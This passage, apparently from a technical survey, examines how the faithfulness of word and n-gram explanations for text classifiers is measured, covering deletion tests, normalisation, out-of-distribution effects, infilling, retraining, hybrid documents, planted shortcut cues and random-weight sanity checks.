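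Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For the convolutional network, the main argument for these two measures is that they take less computation. The averages of the top three measures barely differ, given a standard error of about half a point on each percentage, but monotonicity needs 17 times as many model runs. With BERT, comprehensiveness had a clearer lead, at 76.69% against 73.60% for sufficiency.

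The figures for the top-word flip are very low mostly because of ties. Deleting one word rarely changes the prediction, so both explanations usually score zero, and a tie counts as a failure. Even the best measures reached only 75%. About a quarter of the time, comprehensiveness rated random scores as highly as an explanation from an established method, or higher. A comparison of two explanations for a single text is therefore weak evidence. Averages over many texts are much more reliable.

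Random scores are also a very weak baseline. An explanation that used a dictionary to highlight emotional words in a review, without consulting the network, would be unfaithful by construction. But deleting the words it highlighted, such as "excellent" and "terrible", would still change most sentiment predictions more than deleting random words. A measure could therefore have high diagnosticity and still be unable to distinguish a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. Ranking n-grams by filter score would probably also beat random deletion easily, even if the ranking mixed up evidence for and against the prediction.

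Chan and colleagues had to assume that the established method in each pair is more faithful than the random scores. They prove that if this assumption is wrong with probability at most ε, their estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most ε, but they can't measure ε. As *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) notes, nobody has access to the true reasons for a prediction. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) reduces the dependence on random scores by editing models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, but its explanations are written in sentences rather than given as highlights.

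Some of the measures also overlap with the methods they are used to evaluate. Word omission scores each word by how much the probability falls when the word is removed, and the importance correlation compares each word's score with that same fall. Word omission therefore always gets a correlation of 1, whether or not the falls reflect how the network combined its evidence.

### Why scores from different models are not comparable

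*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which perfectly faithful explanations get different comprehensiveness scores. Two linear models each take four inputs, all equal to 1, and output 1.0. In the first, the inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Deleting them in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.75. In the second, they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average is 0.90. The second score is higher because that model relies more heavily on fewer inputs.

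Comprehensiveness also depends on how a model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues compared a model in which either of two inputs is enough to produce an effect with a model that needs both. The highest comprehensiveness any ranking could reach was 0.6 for the first model and 0.925 for the second. A filter whose second-highest n-gram scores almost as high as its top one resembles the first model. A convolutional classifier could therefore have low comprehensiveness on repetitive reviews even with the best possible ranking.

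The limits differed just as much in real transformers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores across models without correcting for this difference.

Their correction finds the lowest and highest scores that any deletion order can produce for the text and model, and rescales the actual score:

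normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

An exact calculation has to try every order, and a 12-word text has 479 million of them. For longer texts, they therefore use a beam search, which extends only the most promising orders at each step. Keeping five orders was enough for most of their datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. They suspect that some words in the news articles affect the output only when removed together.

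Carton and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction that needs only one extra run, on an empty text. They call the resulting fall in probability the null difference:

null difference = p_c(x) − p_c(empty text)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

Sufficiency here is again the fall in probability, but a higher normalised value is better. Carton and colleagues count negative falls as zero and limit the normalised values to the range from 0 to 1. After this correction, the empty explanations for friendly Wikipedia comments had low sufficiency, because the network would have predicted "no attack" without any text.

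However, the null difference is a poor upper limit when a text contains evidence against the prediction. In the invented review, an empty text would give a probability of 0.5, so the null difference is 0.39. Deleting the three phrases of praise lowers the probability by 0.79, because "screen scratches" remains. The search by Edin and colleagues would find this larger fall.

Neither correction is essential for comparing explanations of a single network. Edin and colleagues found that normalisation often changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within each model. However, the comparison has to use the same trained weights. Carton and colleagues found that both measures kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had levelled off, so two equally accurate saved versions of a network can get different scores.

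### A protocol for comparing the three rankings

It would be useful to compare rankings of n-grams by filter score, by contribution and by deletion effect, using the same texts and the same trained convolutional classifier, but no published study appears to have done so.

In *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) came closest to a deletion test of the highest-scoring n-grams. They ranked a text classifier's filters by LRP, by slope or at random, and switched off the top ones. With seven filters off, accuracy on Yelp reviews was 59.7% when the filters were chosen by LRP, 63% when chosen by slope and 99.3% when chosen at random. But they didn't rank filters by score, and they left the text unchanged because deleting a word also alters the neighbouring n-grams.

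The comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Train a network with one linear layer after pooling, and set aside texts that played no part in its training. Record z and the predicted class for each text.
2. List the selected n-grams. For each, record its highest filter score, its total contribution toward the predicted class across all the filters that selected it, and the fall in support for that class (measured in z) when it alone is missing.
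3. Rank the n-grams by each of the three numbers. Add a fourth ranking by filter score that leaves out filters opposed to the predicted class.
4. Delete n-grams in the order of each ranking until a fixed number of words is gone, and record z, the probability and the predicted class. Then keep only those words and record the same values.
5. Repeat the deletions with random n-grams of the same lengths.

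Step 4 counts words rather than n-grams because n-grams can overlap. Three three-word n-grams contain nine words if they are separate, but may contain only five if they overlap. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) faced the same problem in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, where they compared single-word explanations with longer ones. They deleted the same number of distinct words for every method and for their random baseline.

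When a test deletes n-grams, the words deleted at random for comparison should also be adjacent. Deleting three neighbouring words from the middle of a text destroys five three-word n-grams, while deleting three scattered words can destroy nine. Scattered random deletion would therefore disrupt the input more and make the real rankings look worse than they are.

The table shows how much the probability of a positive review might fall after one, two and three deletions from the invented review. The example includes "is excellent", which is not a selected n-gram and has a contribution of zero, to show the effect of deleting the runner-up too.

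| Ranking | One phrase | Two phrases | Three phrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filter score | 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| contribution | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| deletion effect | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

The ranking by filter score does badly because its second phrase, "screen scratches", counts against the prediction. Without the opposing filter, the ranking matches the one by contribution. If the same happened on real data, highlighting high-scoring n-grams would be reasonable as long as the display separated evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. If the ranking by contribution still did much better without the opposing filters, the size of the output weights would matter too, and filter scores alone would be a poor guide.

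The ranking by deletion effect has an unfair advantage because it comes from the same operation as the test. After one deletion, no other ranking of the same n-grams can lower z further. Its lead at that point is best read as a measure of how much the other rankings lose by ignoring runners-up. It can lose that lead after more deletions. For example, deleting "works perfectly" and "is excellent" lowers the probability by 0.56, compared with 0.30 for the top two phrases in the deletion-effect ranking.

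The rankings also differ in how much computation they need. A single run of the network provides all the scores and contributions, but each deletion effect needs a separate run. This is quick for a sentence but slower for an IMDB review, which averages 193 words in Chan and colleagues' data and may contain over a hundred selected n-grams.

Many texts will have the same top n-gram in all the rankings, so an average over the whole dataset would hide any differences between the rankings. Reporting how often the top n-grams differ, and comparing the rankings' results on those texts, would be more informative. Grouping the texts by the gap between each top n-gram and its runner-up would then show whether the rankings fail mainly where a review repeats itself.

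## When the deletion test itself misleads

A review with three words deleted from the middle is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may change because the text is damaged as well as because evidence is missing. Researchers have long known about this problem, but the uncorrected deletion test is still common. For example, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) masks words to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

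In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact pictures to 0.5% on the damaged ones. But new networks trained on damaged pictures reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information. Much of the first network's failure came from not having been trained on such pictures.

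Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the problem but reject the usual account of it. They argue that when a tester replaces words and a trained network's output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. The trouble is that the change may not reflect what the network learned from its data, which is what people expect an explanation to do. Suppose someone trains a network to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by swapping it for a special mask token. The network never saw that token in training, so its output for the token depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. Each importance score therefore compares the network's output for a word with an arbitrary output for the mask token.

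### Four ways to remove a phrase

In a one-layer convolutional classifier, the damage is easy to locate. Removing "did n't work" from the negative review affects only five of a three-word filter's n-grams, and all the others keep exactly the same scores. What replaces the five depends on how the tester removes the phrase:

| Removal method | Three-word n-grams around the gap |
|---|---|
| closing the gap | all lights overall; lights overall a |
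| zero vectors | all lights 0; lights 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 overall; 0 overall a |
| padding token | all lights PAD; lights PAD PAD; PAD PAD PAD; PAD PAD overall; PAD overall a |
| unknown-word token | all lights UNK; lights UNK UNK; UNK UNK UNK; UNK UNK overall; UNK overall a |

Closing the gap leaves only real words, but it gives them new neighbours and can move them to different filter slots. Removing "not" from "is not useful" makes "is" and "useful" adjacent, so a three-word filter can no longer score "is" in its first slot and "useful" in its third.

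Zero vectors, which Arras and colleagues used, avoid this problem, but they are not always neutral. Replacing "not" with a zero vector raises the score of "is not useful" from 2.86 to 6.26. If ordinary words average −1 in that slot, the zero vector scores higher than the average word, so 6.26 is too high. Some networks, including Kim's original design, also add a constant to each filter's scores. An n-gram made entirely of zeros then scores that constant, and max-pooling selects it if every other n-gram in the text scores lower.

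Many networks pad with zeros, so the padding token and the zero vector are the same. If the network learns a vector for padding instead, it learns it at the edges of texts. A three-word filter then handles a gap of two or more words well, because none of its n-grams has real words on both sides of the gap. Each n-gram resembles the beginning or end of a review, and max-pooling discards positions, so for this filter the damaged review is equivalent to two shorter ones. Removing a single word is worse, since it creates n-grams such as "lights PAD n't" that never occur in training.

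The unknown-word token, UNK, occurs in the middle of real reviews, so it may carry meaning. Two filters selected "UNK fits perfectly" from the positive review, where UNK possibly stood for a product name. Replacing a complaint with UNK could make a filter respond as if the customer had named a product there. Three UNK tokens in a row are also rare in real text.

To see whether any of this affected a result, a tester can check which n-gram each filter selects after the removal. If it is an intact n-gram from the original text, the new pooled value is the runner-up's score. If it contains a blank or crosses the join, the new value is at least partly an artefact of the removal. The tester could also exclude such n-grams and take the maximum over the rest.

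That would not fix keep-only tests, which remove most of the text. Suppose 20 filters that support the negative class each have an output weight difference of −0.1 and pass on at least 1 for any full-length review. Together they subtract at least 2 from z, and training may set the bias to +2 to compensate. If a tester keeps only one short phrase, most of these filters may match nothing in it and pass on zero. The bias then adds 2 to z regardless of the phrase, which by itself gives an 88% probability of a positive review. Removing one phrase from a long review distorts z much less in this way, because most filters still match something in the remaining text.

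Hase and colleagues compared removal methods on two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words with each method and measured accuracy, so they attributed any difference to the method. On movie-review sentences, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate when they replaced the words with zero vectors than when they used mask tokens. RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate when they deleted the words and closed the gaps than when they hid the words from its attention mechanism.

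The two best methods, mask tokens and hidden words, rely on parts that an ordinary convolutional classifier lacks. The results for the other methods may not carry over either. For example, closing the gap left by a deleted word shifts the position of every later word in a transformer, but a convolutional network with max-pooling over the whole text does not use a word's position in the text. Someone testing a convolutional classifier would have to repeat the comparison on it.

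### Nonsense that keeps its label

Networks can also make confident predictions from the remaining words of a text when those words make no sense to a person. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important, as long as the prediction stayed the same. They tested networks that answer questions about a passage, answer questions about a picture, or judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

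When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions about passages shrank to 2.27 words, questions about pictures to 2.30 and sentences to 1.50. People's score on the questions about passages fell from 80.58 to 31.72 when they saw the shortened versions, though by design the network's answers had not changed. When people compared a shortened question with an equally short random selection of words from the original, they preferred the shortened question only 53.70% of the time.

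Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training does not teach a network to give less confident predictions on fragments. Less training did not help. Earlier saved versions of the passage-reading network behaved in much the same way. A small drop in probability on a keep-only test is therefore weak evidence that the kept words would justify the prediction to a person.

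But a fragment that makes no sense to people may still be what the network used. In the invented review from earlier sections, "battery life" alone gives z = 1.6 and an 83% probability of a positive review. Nobody could tell from those two words whether the customer liked the product, yet they added the same 1.6 to z in the full review. Something similar may explain part of the original result. When Feng and colleagues took sentences reduced using one network and gave them to a second network with a different design, the second made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. That suggests the two had learned some of the same odd cues from their shared training data.

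The experiment also showed that importance scores can change sharply after a single deletion. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step but the least important at the third, after only one unimportant word was removed. A ranking calculated only once, like those of Arras and colleagues, misses such changes.

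Random deletion gives a baseline for the damage. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) tested BERT on reviews of a different kind from those it was trained on. When BERT was trained on long IMDB reviews, random highlights had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.16 on other long IMDB reviews but 0.27 on short movie-review sentences. When it was trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, random highlights scored 0.27 and attention weights only 0.22. Without the random baseline, 0.22 might have looked like a sign of faithfulness. The paper recommends judging a method by how far it beats random highlights, which works well if both kinds of deletion do similar damage.

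### Filling the gap with likely words

A tester can avoid holes in the text by putting other words in them. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use BERT to list the words that could fill a gap and average the classifier's output over them:

p(class | text without word i) = Σ_w p(class | text with w in position i) × p(w | rest of the text)

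The sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" shows why this can help. The classifier gave it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890, which makes the comma look fairly important. Replacing the comma with "a" gave 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gave 0.457, but BERT considered "not" unlikely there, so that result counts for little in the average.

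Kim and colleagues trained a convolutional classifier, BERT and a recurrent network, but they don't say which one they used in their main comparison. In that comparison, words that people had labelled neutral received an average importance of 0.053 with infilling and 0.175 with zeros. Infilling takes a lot of computation. Even after dropping very unlikely words, they had to try an average of 791 candidates for each position, and removing a whole n-gram multiplies the combinations.

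Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a flaw in the evidence for infilling. Kim and colleagues had tested their importance scores by replacing words with BERT's suggestions, which is close to how they had produced the scores. Pham and colleagues ran that test and an ordinary deletion test on a BERT classifier of movie reviews. The table shows the area under the probability curve as up to 20% of the words go, so lower is better:

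| How the importance scores remove a word | Test that closes gaps | Test that fills gaps |
|---|---|---|
| closing the gap | 0.4241 | 0.5065 |
| zero or padding | 0.4374 | 0.4970 |
| unknown-word token | 0.4464 | 0.5047 |
| infilling | 0.4732 | 0.4922 |

Each test favours scores that were calculated by removing words in the same way as the test does. A comparison of n-gram rankings should therefore evaluate every ranking with a second removal method as well as the one used to calculate the deletion effects.

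Infilling has a deeper problem with predictable words. Let π be the probability that BERT assigns to the original word. Since that word is one of the candidates, the fall in the classifier's probability is

fall = (1 − π) × (p with the original word − average p with the other words)

BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 97.93% in "a good stepping stone", so the classifier's probability can fall by at most 0.0207, even if its decision depends entirely on that word. Pham and colleagues confirmed this by randomising weights in the classifier three times, and the importance of such words stayed near zero each time.

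The same thing can happen with whole phrases. If one complaint is removed from a review full of them, a language model will probably fill the gap with another, and the classifier's output will barely change. Infilling therefore measures how much a phrase adds to what one could guess from its context, which can differ greatly from the phrase's contribution to z.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses a more targeted test, so far only on images. An image generator repaints the regions an explanation marks as important to look like the classifier's second-choice class. The explanation scores only if the classifier switches to that class, so a switch to an unrelated class such as "jigsaw puzzle" doesn't count. Ordinary deletion tests had ranked the explanation method SmoothGrad first for several convolutional image networks,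 but the new test ranked other methods higher. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had benefited from highlighting scattered pixels, because removing these does more damage.

They also report that their ranking agrees better with people's preferences, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The equivalent test for text would be to replace a complaint with praise and see whether the label changes. This test would need a control, because inserting "works perfectly" into the invented review could raise z by up to 3.0 whichever phrase it replaced. The result would support the explanation only if replacing the phrase it highlights had a larger effect than replacing a random one.

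### Training the network on damaged text

If damaged texts are misleading because the network has never seen any, training it on some should help. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text, with the same label but only a random 5% to 50% of its words. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on damaged texts rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method hardly mattered anymore.

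Training on damaged texts also changed the scores that explanations received. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a random search drew sets of words to keep and chose the set that gave the predicted class the highest probability. Keeping that set raised the probability by 1.5 points on average for ordinary networks, but lowered it by 15.4 points for networks trained on damaged texts. Much of the apparent sufficiency in the ordinary networks was probably due to their odd behaviour on fragments.

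Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their networks to be as unsure as possible about the reduced inputs, while Hase and colleagues trained theirs to predict the original label. After the fine-tuning, questions about passages shrank to an average of 4.97 words instead of 2.27, with no loss of accuracy on intact questions. The Tesla question was reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", which makes some sense. Because the two procedures train different responses to missing evidence, a network could get different faithfulness scores depending on which one is used.

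A text classifier with one convolutional layer is small, so training it on twice as many examples is rarely a problem. The main drawback is that the new network has different weights. A bank or hospital can't use an explanation of its predictions to learn how the classifier already in use reached last year's decisions. The same concern arises for *F-Fidelity* (2024), which uses fine-tuning to reduce the out-of-distribution problem on several kinds of data. The remedy suits people who are still building a classifier and know they will need to explain it.

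For an existing network, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes correcting the class scores instead. It finds that a linear correction, rescaling and shifting the scores, is enough to reduce the bias from missing inputs, though it warns that some kinds of model may be harder to correct. In the example with 20 filters, such a correction could subtract the unearned 2 from z in keep-only tests, but it could not distinguish a real phrase selected by a filter from one that the deletion had created.

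### Removing only part of each word

A gentler option is to damage every word a little, in proportion to its supposed importance. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras set random entries of each word's vector to zero. For a word with importance a, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that an entry survives is

- 1 − a in the soft version of comprehensiveness
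- a in the soft version of sufficiency

The soft versions also account for the size of the importance scores, so they can give different results for two explanations that highlight the same words. An ordinary deletion test gives both explanations the same result, even if one gives the first word a much higher score and the other gives the second word a much higher score.

On four datasets, using BERT and related transformers, the soft measures were better at telling established explanation methods from random scores. Soft comprehensiveness ranked the established method above random scores 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. Part of the gain may come from fewer ties, which count as failures. Ties can occur because both versions treat any rise in the predicted class's probability as zero, and the soft version's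 small random changes to every word may make them rarer.

In a convolutional network, a word's slot score is a sum over the entries of its vector. If each entry is kept with probability q, the slot score averages q times its original value, so a word with an importance of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its score on average in the comprehensiveness test. But the network then takes a maximum over many noisy scores, and some n-gram usually scores above its own average by chance. This makes pooled values too high on average, especially in long reviews. The tester would also have to give every explanation the same total importance, because one that assigns high importance to every word removes more of the text and may look more comprehensive for that reason alone.

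### Why retraining answers another question

In their remove-and-retrain test, Hooker and colleagues remove the parts an explanation method marks as important from every training and test example, then train new networks on what remains. The method passes if accuracy falls further than it does after random removal. They trained five networks for each version of the data. Several popular methods did no better than random removal.

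When several words carry the same evidence, the result of deleting some and retraining is hard to interpret. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a retrained network can still learn to classify the review. Madsen, Meade and colleagues address this by recalculating the importance scores after each round of retraining (*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, 2021). Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should pick "liked", and the next round removes it too.

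They tested recurrent networks and RoBERTa on eight datasets and found that no method was consistently the most faithful. On one dataset of sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa and −13.9% for the recurrent network, where a score of zero means no better than random masking. Because the results differ so much between architectures, they are a poor guide to convolutional classifiers.

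The pattern of removals can also reveal the label. If "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, a new network can learn that any remaining "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make an explanation method look worse than it is but never better. Image studies have found related problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test favours blurry highlights.

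Even without these problems, the test examines a different network from the one that made the original prediction. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on "excellent" and ignores "love it", which appears in the same reviews. If a tester removes "excellent" from all the data and trains a new network, it will learn to use "love it" and be just as accurate. The test would suggest that "excellent" was unimportant, though deleting it would have changed the original classifier's predictions.

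An unfaithful explanation can also pass the test. If an explanation highlights both phrases, removing both lowers the new network's accuracy, so the explanation passes even though the original classifier never used "love it". Retraining measures whether the data contain other information that could replace the removed words, but a faithfulness test has to measure whether a particular network used them.

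Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one they wanted to explain, but they consider it very likely that inputs whose removal lowers accuracy were informative to the original. Madsen and colleagues go further, saying that their test evaluates an architecture, not a specific trained network. Their test can still help someone choose an explanation method for a task, but it can't support a claim about why a network classified a particular review as negative.

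### Keeping 5% of the vocabulary

The experiment in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data* (Marzban and Crick, 2021) is easy to misread in this way. Marzban and Crick trained a convolutional sentiment classifier on IMDB reviews, ranked all 23,363 words in its vocabulary by importance, and trained new networks on only the highest-ranked words. The classifier had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer, and its max-pooling took the maximum over neighbouring values instead of over the whole review.

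They calculated a word's importance by adding up its scores in all five slots of all 32 first-layer filters:

importance(w) = Σ_j Σ_k w · f_j(k) = w · g

Here f_j(k) is slot k of filter j, and g is the sum of all 160 slots, so the ranking reduces the layer to a single direction. If a word scores +10 in one slot and −10 in another, the two scores cancel, even if both affect the network's output. The formula also leaves out max-pooling, the later layers and how often a word occurs.

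In one set of experiments the word vectors stayed fixed, as in the original network. In the other, training adjusted them too.

| Words available to the new network | Number of words | Accuracy, fixed vectors | Accuracy, trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 23,363 | 83.19% | 85.33% |
| top 10% | 2,337 | 83.67% | not reported |
| top 5% | 1,169 | 82.53% | 84.42% |
| top 0.5% | 117 | 74.62% | not reported |
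| random 5% | 1,169 | not reported | 64.29% |
| all except the top 5% | 22,194 | not reported | 74.52% |

In both sets, using only the top 5% of words lowered accuracy by less than a point. With about 5,000 test reviews, each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so these gaps could be due to chance. The control without the top words is more informative because accuracy fell by almost 11 points even though 95% of the vocabulary remained. The ranking therefore clearly identified words that the others could not fully replace.

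The random 5% is a weaker control because most words in any vocabulary are rare, so a random selection leaves many reviews almost empty. The 1,169 most frequent words would be a fairer comparison. Repeating the ranking with untrained filters would also show how much of its success comes from the word vectors alone.

These results do not establish that the original network relied on the top words, because Marzban and Crick never removed a word from a review and ran that network again. Every accuracy in the table, except those for the full vocabulary, comes from a new network trained only on the retained words. The original network could have relied heavily on many words outside the top 5%, and the new networks would have learned to classify reviews without them.

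Another of their experiments has the same weakness. They copied the original network's first-layer filters, shuffled the slots within each filter, froze them and trained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy fell only from 83.19% to 81.37%, and they concluded that the order of the slots matters much less than their values. But the later layers could adapt to the shuffled filters during training. Shuffling the slots without retraining would have tested how much the original network depended on their order.

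As future work, Marzban and Crick propose testing the network with and without access to its important words. Running the original network on reviews without the 1,169 top words would test their ranking more directly. But if those words are common, this would remove much of the text from many reviews, so the test would need a control that removes equally frequent words from the same reviews.

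## Tests in which the right answer is known

In deletion and retraining tests, nobody knows beforehand which words a network relied on. Researchers can set the right answer in advance by controlling the texts or their labels so that a network can reach the right class only by using particular words. They then check whether an explanation identifies those words.

Evidence that people have marked is not a safe substitute for a known right answer. Agreement with it shows only that an explanation is plausible, and *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that such comparisons invite confirmation bias. A correct explanation can also disagree with the annotator. In the 20 Newsgroups posts, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. An explanation of a convolutional network's prediction marked the name as evidence for that topic, but the human annotator had not. Poerner,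 Roth and Schütze (2018) point out in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* that networks probably do learn to use the name.

### Hybrid documents

Poerner and colleagues mixed sentences from different documents and checked whether explanations pointed to the right ones. They trained five kinds of network on Yelp reviews and newsgroup posts. One was a convolutional network with five-word filters, max-pooling over the whole text and a single linear layer after it. The test has four steps:

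1. Split the test documents into sentences, shuffle them and join them ten at a time.
2. Classify each mixed document, and discard it if none of its sentences comes from the predicted class.
3. Find the word that the explanation ranks as most relevant to the predicted class.
4. Count a hit if that word comes from a document with the predicted label.

These texts have no gaps. The shuffling also has little effect on a convolutional network that pools over the whole text, because each join between sentences creates at most four new n-grams for a five-word filter.

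The table shows how often several explanation methods scored a hit for the convolutional network. To score a word, the deletion methods remove each run of one, three or seven words that contains it and average the resulting drops in the class score.

| How the method ranks words | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| contribution to one class score (LRP) | 86% | 89% |
| word vector times slope of the probability | 95% | 81% |
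| size of the class score's slope | 68% | 79% |
| deletion of one word | 61% | 82% |
| deletion of three words | 59% | 76% |
| deletion of seven words | 70% | 84% |
| random choice | 66% | 21% |

On Yelp, deleting one or three words did worse than choosing a word at random. Poerner and colleagues note that such methods can fail when a text contains more relevant words than one deletion covers. In a mostly positive mixed review, another phrase may score almost as high on the same filter as each piece of praise, so deleting that praise barely lowers the positive score. A lone complaint has no such backup, and its filter may add a little to the positive score while adding a lot to the negative one. Deleting the complaint could then lower the positive score more than deleting any single word of praise. This would explain the below-chance result, but nobody has checked it.

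The 95% in the second row supports measuring contributions to z, the difference between the two class scores. For two classes,

∂p/∂w_t = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂w_t

where p is the probability of the positive class and w_t is the vector of word t. Since p(1 − p) is the same for every word in a text, this method ranks words by their contributions to z. LRP started from the predicted class's score alone and scored nine points lower. Poerner and colleagues suggest that a network with two classes has little incentive to keep their scores separate. With the twenty newsgroup topics there is no single z, and LRP did better.

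They also tested a variant of LIME that runs the network on pieces of the text up to six words long and fits a linear model to the outputs. Its best version for this network scored 94% and 90%. Redundancy is less of a problem for this method because such a short piece rarely contains a second phrase that could support the same prediction.

The answer key for hybrid documents is imperfect because a positive review may contain complaints and almost certainly contains neutral sentences. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between methods more than the percentages. The test also checks only the top-ranked word, and none of the methods ranked words or n-grams by filter score.

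### Planted shortcuts

Planting a cue in the training data makes the right answer more certain. Real data sometimes contain such cues by accident. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, imitate this with special tokens that occur nowhere else in the data. They insert the tokens into copies of real texts, label each copy according to its tokens, and add the copies to the original training set, increasing its size by 20%.

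They then train one network on the mixed data and another on the original data. The first should classify nearly every planted test text correctly, and the second should do no better than chance. Both conditions held, with accuracy on planted texts of at least 99.7% for the networks trained on mixed data and 50% for the others. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of cue to determine the label: a single token, a token that counted only if a second token was present, and the order of two tokens. For the two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token was informative by itself.

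They measured precision, which is the share of the top k words that belong to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. These are the results for an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) when they ranked words by multiplying each word's vector by the slope of the output:

| Planted cue | Short movie reviews | IMDB reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| one token | 100% | 100% | 100% |
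| token that needs another | 76% | 35% | 68% |
| ordered pair | 92% | 81% | 88% |

This method would have looked perfect if only single tokens had been tested. It also failed on BERT, where its precision for single tokens was between 29% and 59%. Using the size of the slope alone gave a precision of at least 99% on BERT for seven of the nine combinations of dataset and cue. On the LSTM, it reached only about 50% for two-token cues, which is the score for finding one of the two tokens every time. Because the best method changed with the architecture, we can't use these results to choose one for a convolutional classifier.

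Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, make sure that the network uses the cue by also weakening everything else. In a two-class dataset, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A network that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

When r = 0.5, the original text does not help predict the label, so an accuracy of 97% on a thousand test texts can come only from the cue.

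One experiment assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with attention weights classified over 97% of the test reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. A faithful explanation should have given them nearly all of the attention.

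In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. Those in the first half were also all "a" or all "the", but chosen at random. Over 11 training runs, the informative articles received an average of 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones about 12.6%, so a reader could not have told from the weights which articles mattered.

### Random weights

An explanation that depends on what a network learned should change when the learned weights are removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, working from the output layer back towards the input, and compared the explanations at each stage. They also compared explanations of networks trained on shuffled labels with those of normally trained networks.

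Plain slopes and Grad-CAM (the image method behind Grad-CAM-Text) passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture even when every weight was random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. For methods that multiply the input by a slope, the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible because it was in the input. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge explanations.

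Ranking n-grams by filter score fails this check at the first stage. Randomising only the output weights of a one-layer convolutional classifier makes its predictions arbitrary, but every filter still selects the same n-gram with the same score, so the highlights stay the same. Contributions change because they include the output weights. The thresholds from Jacovi and colleagues would also change, since they depend on the network's predictions.

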